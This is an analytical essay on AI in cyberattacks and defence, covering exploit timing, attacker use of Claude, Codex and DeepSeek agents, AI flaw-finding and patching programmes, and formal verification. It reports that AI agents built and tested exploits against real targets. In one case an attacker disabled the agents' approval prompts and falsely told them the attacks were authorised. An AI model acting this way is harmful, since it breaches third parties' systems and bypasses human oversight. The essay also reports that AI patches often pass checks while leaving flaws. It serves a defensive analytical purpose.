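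The firewalls were a special case because the maker installs the same build on many devices, so attackers could study one copy and calculate the positions they needed in advance. Even then, only about one attempt in ten worked, and most failures were timeouts. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts on each device would break into 65 per cent of them. The failures probably weren't independent, since a device that times out once may do so every time, but a 10 per cent success rate should still concern owners if attackers can keep trying.

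Skilled people also needed little time to exploit the memory-safety flaws. Dream's attackers began on 23 October, two days after the patch. By the 25th, the security company Trail of Bits had a working exploit, which its chief executive described as reliable on ordinary servers with address randomisation enabled. The company did not publish it. If it had, or if criminals had built something similar, PHP2Shell could have become the disaster people feared. The difficulty of exploiting this flaw limited how many machines attackers could breach much more than it delayed the first breach.

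Two cases can't establish a rule, but other cases fit the same pattern. React2Shell was a deserialization flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use to build pages on the server. Attackers could exploit it without guessing memory addresses. Cloudflare saw scanning and exploitation attempts within hours of its disclosure on 3 December 2025, according to a post listed by SecuritySenses. Cloudflare's programme This Week in NET reported more than a billion attempts in the first 11 days. Six months later, React2Shell still ranked fifth among the flaws attacked on the sensors of the security company F5 (2026). These figures count attempts and aren't evidence that AI built the exploits. Attackers have long been able to add a simple exploit to their scanning software within hours.

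When a flaw can be exploited with one ordinary request, an attack can therefore spread within hours of someone deciding to launch it, with or without AI. With a flaw like PHP2Shell, the attacker must first make the exploit work on many different builds. A more capable model could help most with that step, but nobody has yet documented a mass attack in which one did.

### How strong the evidence of AI use is elsewhere

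Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attackers' systems, along with hacking tools set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* notes that AI's exact role is unclear. The attackers could have used the models to write the PHP exploit, to translate documents or for something else.

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a case that provides much better evidence. An attacker had broken into a server and was using it to attack others, and the server's owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning up. The folder contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and Codex, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. Claude had researched known flaws, built tools to exploit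 them and tested whether they gave access, with little further direction. This is direct evidence of AI building exploits for known flaws in real attacks, but it doesn't establish how soon after a patch the attacker used them.

CloudSEK, a company that monitors online threats, found transcripts from several AI agents in another attacker's exposed folder. The attacker had turned off all of the agents' requests for approval and told them that the targets had authorised the attacks. The folder also contained more than 12,000 records of administrator accounts that the attacker had secretly created on WordPress sites. The transcripts are good evidence that agents took part in the attacks, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many exploits the agents wrote.

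Unit 42 studied an agent that used a DeepSeek model to look for vulnerable targets. The agent exposed the operation by starting a file server in its own home folder. Its logs contain strong evidence of AI use, but the agent downloaded public exploits rather than writing its own.

The best-known case is an older one. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). The basic claim is credible because Anthropic could see how the group used its model. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports scepticism about Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent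 of the work. The percentage also depends on how one counts tasks, since choosing a target is one short task and checking its servers may be thousands.

| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Evidence that AI built exploits |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut agents | Strong: recovered files and two companies' analyses | Strong, but with help from public material |
| OALABS | Strong: recovered sessions | Strong |
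| CloudSEK | Strong: agents' transcripts | Unclear |
| Unit 42 | Strong: session logs | None: it used public exploits |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fairly strong: the developer's own records | Unclear |
| PHP2Shell, firewall attacks | Moderate: AI tools on the attackers' systems | Weak |
| PHP2Shell, first attempt | None | None |
| React2Shell | None in Cloudflare's or F5's figures | None |

There is no evidence in any of these cases that AI brought forward the first attack on a flaw. The PaperCut agents arrived after other attackers. The group that attacked the firewalls began six days after the first recorded PHP2Shell attempt. Nothing links that attempt, or the early attempts to exploit React2Shell, to AI.

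Investigators also learned about several of these operations only because the attackers, or their agents, had left files where others could read them. A careful attacker using the same tools would leave little more than the traces of an ordinary break-in. The documented cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably make attackers who use AI look clumsier than they are.

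## Finding and removing flaws before attackers use them

Attackers broke into hundreds of PaperCut servers through flaws that nobody had removed in time. Defenders can use the same AI models that write exploits to search for flaws, and several large programmes have done so since 2025. These programmes have found flaws much faster than people can repair them.

### Four programmes

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven computer systems had to find and patch, without human help, flaws that the organisers had planted in copies of real open-source projects. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, according to *SoK*. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped to run the contest.

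DARPA states that the teams patched 68 per cent of the flaws they identified. This seems to be a mistake, because the 43 flaws they patched are 80 per cent of the 54 they found and 68 per cent of the contest's 63 challenges. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses a total of 70 flaws, of which the teams would have found 77 per cent and patched 61 per cent. By either total, the systems did far better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent.

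A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA's figure of $152 is the cost per successful task, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. They wrote 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C flaws. Six is a small sample, but memory-safety flaws are most common in C.

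Anthropic's search of open-source software, part of Project Glasswing, covers much more code. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent of those real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including 3,225 without an independent review, and knew that 629 of these 5,087, or 12 per cent, had been fixed.

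In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a similar share for serious flaws, with 75 of 530 reported flaws repaired, and attributed this partly to the 90 days that maintainers get. Six months later the overall share was no higher, although many of the reports were newer. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the low number of patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

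Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger about five months into the project. The ledger listed 202 repaired flaws, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91 per cent of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than repaired ones. This objection is weaker because most findings were still waiting for a repair. The 247 were 9 per cent of the ledger, about what one would expect if 91 per cent were real.

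The findings classed as "real," though, include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity says that cURL's maintainer received five findings and accepted one as a vulnerability.

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026. Trail of Bits' engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws, check every finding and write patches for the maintainers. In the first week they proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, which had accepted 37 of them by the time Trail of Bits published *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). According to Trail of Bits, the project has now reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and produced 679 patches, 472 of which have been accepted. Some of this work improves tests or reliability rather than removing a vulnerability.

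Mozilla had the best repair rate. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in all of April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, but it bases that rating on the kind of crash and generally doesn't check whether someone could build an exploit.

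| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Repaired | Reached users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 | Does not apply |
| Anthropic, open-source software | 37,966 suspected | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 | Unknown |
| Patch the Planet | 2,055 issues reported | Engineers check each before reporting it | 472 accepted patches | Unknown |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 | Most users, through automatic updates |

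Anthropic warns that a patch a project has accepted may not be in a release yet, and that many users may not have installed it even after it is released.

### The load on maintainers

Mozilla could fix so many flaws because it controls its own code and pays people to work on it. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Companies that used Anthropic's tools on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than the open-source projects did in the first months of Glasswing.

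Many open-source projects depend on one or two volunteers. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each. If a volunteer has five hours a week, and checking a report and fixing the flaw takes ten hours, 7.5 reports would take 15 weeks, even if nobody else reported anything. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seeking agreement with maintainers on a pace before sending a project many findings, except for flaws that attackers are already using.

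A slower pace also has a drawback, because someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them, but there is no way to know how many flaws attackers found.

Exaggerated severity ratings add to maintainers' work. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have almost no basis for deciding what to repair first. Trail of Bits advises projects to write down what they count as a vulnerability and how severe each kind is, and to point AI models to this document. The company found that one cryptography project's existing security documentation greatly reduced false alarms. It also considers duplicate reports fairly easy to remove automatically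 by comparing the lines of code that each report mentions.

A good report can lead to fixes very quickly. After Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, the library's maintainers wrote and accepted all eight fixes within hours.

### Writing and checking patches with AI

If AI finds the flaws, it could also write the repairs. An automatic system usually checks a patch in four steps:

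1. Apply it to the source code.
2. Compile the program.
3. Run the project's existing tests.
4. Run the input that used to trigger the flaw.

A bad patch can pass all four checks. Suppose a model fixes the server by enlarging its 64-byte buffer to 200 bytes. The attacker's 200-byte message now fits and the old tests still pass, but the attacker can still overflow the buffer with a 300-byte message.

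Success rates for automated repair have risen quickly. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) cites an early Google system that fixed 15 per cent of the crashes that fuzzers had found. For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 63 crashes from the final and reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws (71 per cent), while a model from 2025 repaired 33 of them.

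Depending on the combination, between 20 and 40 per cent of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. These figures imply that the weakest combination got about 60 patches past the checks and the best only about 56, so someone relying on the checks alone would have chosen the weakest. Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did, for example by leaving a function early and skipping the rest of its work. Others treated the symptom rather than the underlying flaw. Letting a model choose among patches from three different agents gave better results than using a single agent, but using more than three didn't reliably help.

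*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company 1Password, reports much worse results for six complicated flaws in software such as Linux and Chrome. Of the 6,080 patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, 26 per cent removed the flaw without side effects. About half left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and a fifth removed it but changed how the program behaved, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. The models often blocked the one attack they had seen but missed similar code elsewhere.

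The 26 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how well AI patching works in practice. 1Password gave the models some wrong information. flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the study's automatic grader was wrong about a third of the time and that 1Password did not compare the models with human programmers. The post adds that human maintainers also released faulty fixes for two of the programs. Trail of Bits, which works with OpenAI, also argues that the test misrepresents AI patching.

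Reviewers disagree even about good patches, so it is important to compare AI patches with human ones. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers re-reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. Some rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect the reviewer's taste or mood. These factors don't easily explain Team Atlanta's result, however, because its reviewers looked for patches that left the flaw in place or broke something, rather than for untidy code.

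Writing the patch is now often a small part of fixing a flaw. It took 45 minutes on average in DARPA's contest, whereas the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks to patch. Someone also has to decide how the program should behave, review the change, adapt it to older versions and coordinate the release. AI can speed up some of this. Trail of Bits reports using it to cut the time to adapt a fix to older versions from days to hours, with people still reviewing the result.

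Other steps cannot be sped up. For example, a memory leak that crashes a server after three days of use won't appear in a one-hour test. If patches were ready instantly but organisations still needed 43 days to install them everywhere, as in Verizon's data, the total would fall only from about 57 days to 43. Letting agents install patches would save more time, but *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that the field has not yet built agents whose authority is bounded or whose actions people can audit.

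### Protection before the patch is installed

Owners can protect machines in other ways while they wait for a patch or test it.

| Measure | What it stops | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Attacks on machines whose owners would have waited | Every machine at once, if the update is faulty |
| Patching without a restart | The same attacks as an ordinary patch | Little, but it works only for some patches |
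| Blocking rules | Attacks that resemble known ones | Legitimate requests that look similar |
| Switching off a feature | All attacks that need the feature | Anything that depends on it |
| Leaving the public internet | Direct attacks by strangers | Remote work and public services |

Software makers can limit the damage from a faulty automatic update by sending it to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its July 2024 update to 1 per cent of its customers' machines and waited, it might have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. But when a security patch is released this way, attackers can study the first copies while the remaining machines are still unpatched.

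A system can patch a running program without a restart by loading a corrected copy of the faulty function into memory and redirecting calls to it. This works well for fixes such as adding a missing length check. It is much harder when the patch changes how the program arranges its data, because the data already in memory are still arranged the old way. Microsoft offers this kind of patching for some versions of Windows, which normally still need a restart every three months. Owners still have to test the patch, and patching does not remove an intruder who is already on the machine.

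A blocking rule works in a filter between the internet and the vulnerable program. Cloudflare's filter stopped at least one of the PaperCut attacks. A provider can protect thousands of customers within minutes, but attackers can often disguise a request to get past the rule. In December 2021, many filters looked for a piece of text used in attacks on Log4j, and attackers soon found other ways to write it. Changing the filter is also risky. Cloudflare caused an outage on 5 December 2025 while adjusting its filter to protect customers from React2Shell. The outage affected about 28 per cent of its web traffic for about 25 minutes.

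Switching off a feature is more thorough. WannaCry couldn't infect an unpatched Windows machine through SMBv1 if that protocol was disabled, but some old scanners and file servers work only with SMBv1. Apple's Lockdown Mode, meant for people whom skilled attackers may target, switches off many features, including some that make websites faster.

Taking a machine off the public internet protects it against flaws that nobody has found yet. This suits machines such as PaperCut servers, most of which don't need to be reachable from the internet. It doesn't help a public website, and an attacker who gets into the office network some other way can still reach the machine. Staff who work from home need a remote-access product to connect to the machine, and that product may have flaws of its own.

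### Removing whole families of flaws

A change of design can prevent thousands of flaws that would otherwise have to be patched one at a time. Android's experience with Rust, described earlier, is the best evidence that a memory-safe language does this in new code, but old code remains a problem.

Tools can already translate C into Rust, but the result tends to keep C's way of handling memory and marks much of the code as unsafe, so it is little safer than the original. DARPA began a programme in 2024 to automate translation into the kind of Rust that a skilled programmer would write. In December 2025, the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt described a goal of having one engineer translate a million lines of code in a month. At that rate, Linux's 40 million lines would take one engineer 40 months. Hunt later said that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows with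 AI.

A translation also needs checking, for example by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigating every difference. AI has made this kind of comparison faster. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the company's Codex tool wrote the code needed to compare programs that implement the same standards, and estimates that Codex did weeks or months of work in days. But even a faithful translation keeps the old program's logic flaws, such as a missing password check.

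Isolation, as in a browser's sandbox, limits what an attacker gains from flaws that remain. Several outside researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla then made those templates unchangeable by default in the privileged process outside the sandbox. When its staff later read the logs of the AI search, they found many attempts to use the same technique, all of which failed.

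The barriers can have flaws too. Mythos Preview found a gap in the checks on data leaving RLBox, a barrier that Firefox puts around code from other projects. In another case, a sandboxed process could send an image to the privileged process for decoding, so a flaw in the image decoder would have let an attacker past the barrier.

Formal verification is the most thorough way to remove flaws. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a deliberately small operating-system core that leaves jobs such as storing files to separate programs). Its developers in Australia finished the main proof in 2009. The kernel then had about 8,700 lines of C and had taken about two person-years to design and write. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

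The developers first wrote a specification, an exact description of what each operation should do. They then proved that the C code does only what the specification allows, for every input and in every state the kernel can reach, so the proved code can't contain a buffer overflow or use memory after freeing it. While comparing the C code with the design, they found 160 errors. Testing had found only 16 of them.

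The proof originally assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly, that the processor worked as described, and that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of machine-level code were right. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The proof doesn't rule out information leaks through timing or dangerous behavior that the specification itself permits, and it doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel.

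seL4 has also done well in a practical test. In a DARPA project, professional attackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and failed to break through to the parts that mattered for flight. But its cost of about 2.3 person-years per thousand lines would mean 92,000 person-years for Linux.

AI could reduce the labor that formal verification requires. The Cambridge computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. His main reason is that a small, reliable program checks every step of a proof and rejects any invalid proof a model writes. Patches have no such checker, which is why so many wrong ones pass. People would still have to write the specification and check that it describes what they want. Neither Kleppmann's forecast nor Hunt's goal is a measurement of the labor needed for a finished system,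 and even a hundredfold reduction would leave 920 person-years of work for Linux.

### Who gains in the long run

Mozilla is the most prominent optimist. Its technology chief, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all", as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The increase to 271 with Mythos shows how much a better model can find, but it doesn't show that the flaws are running out. Evidence for that would be an even better model finding fewer flaws, and Mozilla says it has not yet found all the old flaws in Firefox.

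Defenders have an advantage in new code because they can search it for flaws before releasing it. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and the developers fixed three of them within days of adding the faulty code. Mozilla plans to scan every change to Firefox as programmers add it.

Some evidence also suggests that repairs take flaws away from attackers. Two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in spring 2026, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found. According to OpenAI, this led five of the six registered Firefox entrants to withdraw. If all five had planned to use that flaw, their findings overlapped to a remarkable degree. But Mozilla was making hundreds of repairs at the time, so some entrants may have withdrawn because it fixed other flaws they planned to use.

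Attackers may have an advantage over defenders because their work has fewer steps. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for owners to install it. The attacker can also work backwards from the released patch. In the model, giving both sides the same better AI doesn't help defenders and can hurt them, but giving it to defenders first does help. The argument that attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all, is weaker because it is less true of programs with several barriers, where attackers need a chain of flaws.

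A hypothetical example shows why, and where the result may not hold. Suppose each step takes ten rounds with the old AI and two with the new one. Releasing a patch takes no time, and installing it on every machine takes 20 rounds at a steady pace. Exposure is the number of rounds in which the attacker has an exploit, multiplied by the share of machines still unpatched.

| Who has the new AI | Exploit ready | Patch released | Exposure in the first 25 rounds | Total exposure |
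|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Round 20 | Round 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Both sides | Round 4 | Round 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Defenders only | Round 16 | Round 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Giving the AI to both sides more than doubles the exposure over the first 25 rounds, but reduces it by two-fifths over the whole race because the patch also arrives sooner. Landolt and colleagues use a fixed set of flaws and count damage over a limited number of rounds, to represent the period after a single release. Their result therefore applies to the transition to a new model and doesn't show whether defenders will eventually run out of flaws to repair. They also took each side's capabilities from a panel of language models, which is weak evidence.

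The benefit of going first is large in both columns, which supports the case for restricted programmes such as Glasswing. But the head start may be short, since an open-weight model caught up with GPT-5.5 within months in the exploit-writing tests described earlier.

Programmers are also using AI to write new code, and much of it is insecure. CyberScoop reports that in tests of 100 models by the security company Veracode, the models introduced a common serious flaw 44 per cent of the time. The average had barely improved from 45 per cent in 2025, although newer models such as GPT-5.5 did better, with nearly 70 per cent of their code passing. The tests left out the most capable models, such as Mythos. Flaws are probably less common in ordinary code, because Veracode sells tools for finding them and designs its tasks so that an insecure solution is easy to write.

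More flawed code need not mean more flaws in use, because that also depends on how fast people remove them. If programmers add a flaws to a product each year, and people remove a share r of the existing ones, the number settles at

a / r

If a program gains 1,000 new flaws a year and a fifth of its existing flaws are removed each year, the total settles at 5,000. If AI doubles the number of new flaws but raises the share removed each year to four-fifths, the total settles at 2,500. Firefox and Chrome could plausibly see such an improvement, since their developers can search every change for flaws and send out repairs automatically. The total never reaches zero while programmers keep adding flaws.

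r is zero for the old routers and hospital scanners that no longer get updates. They don't gain new flaws either, but they keep the ones they have, and better AI lets attackers find and use more of them.
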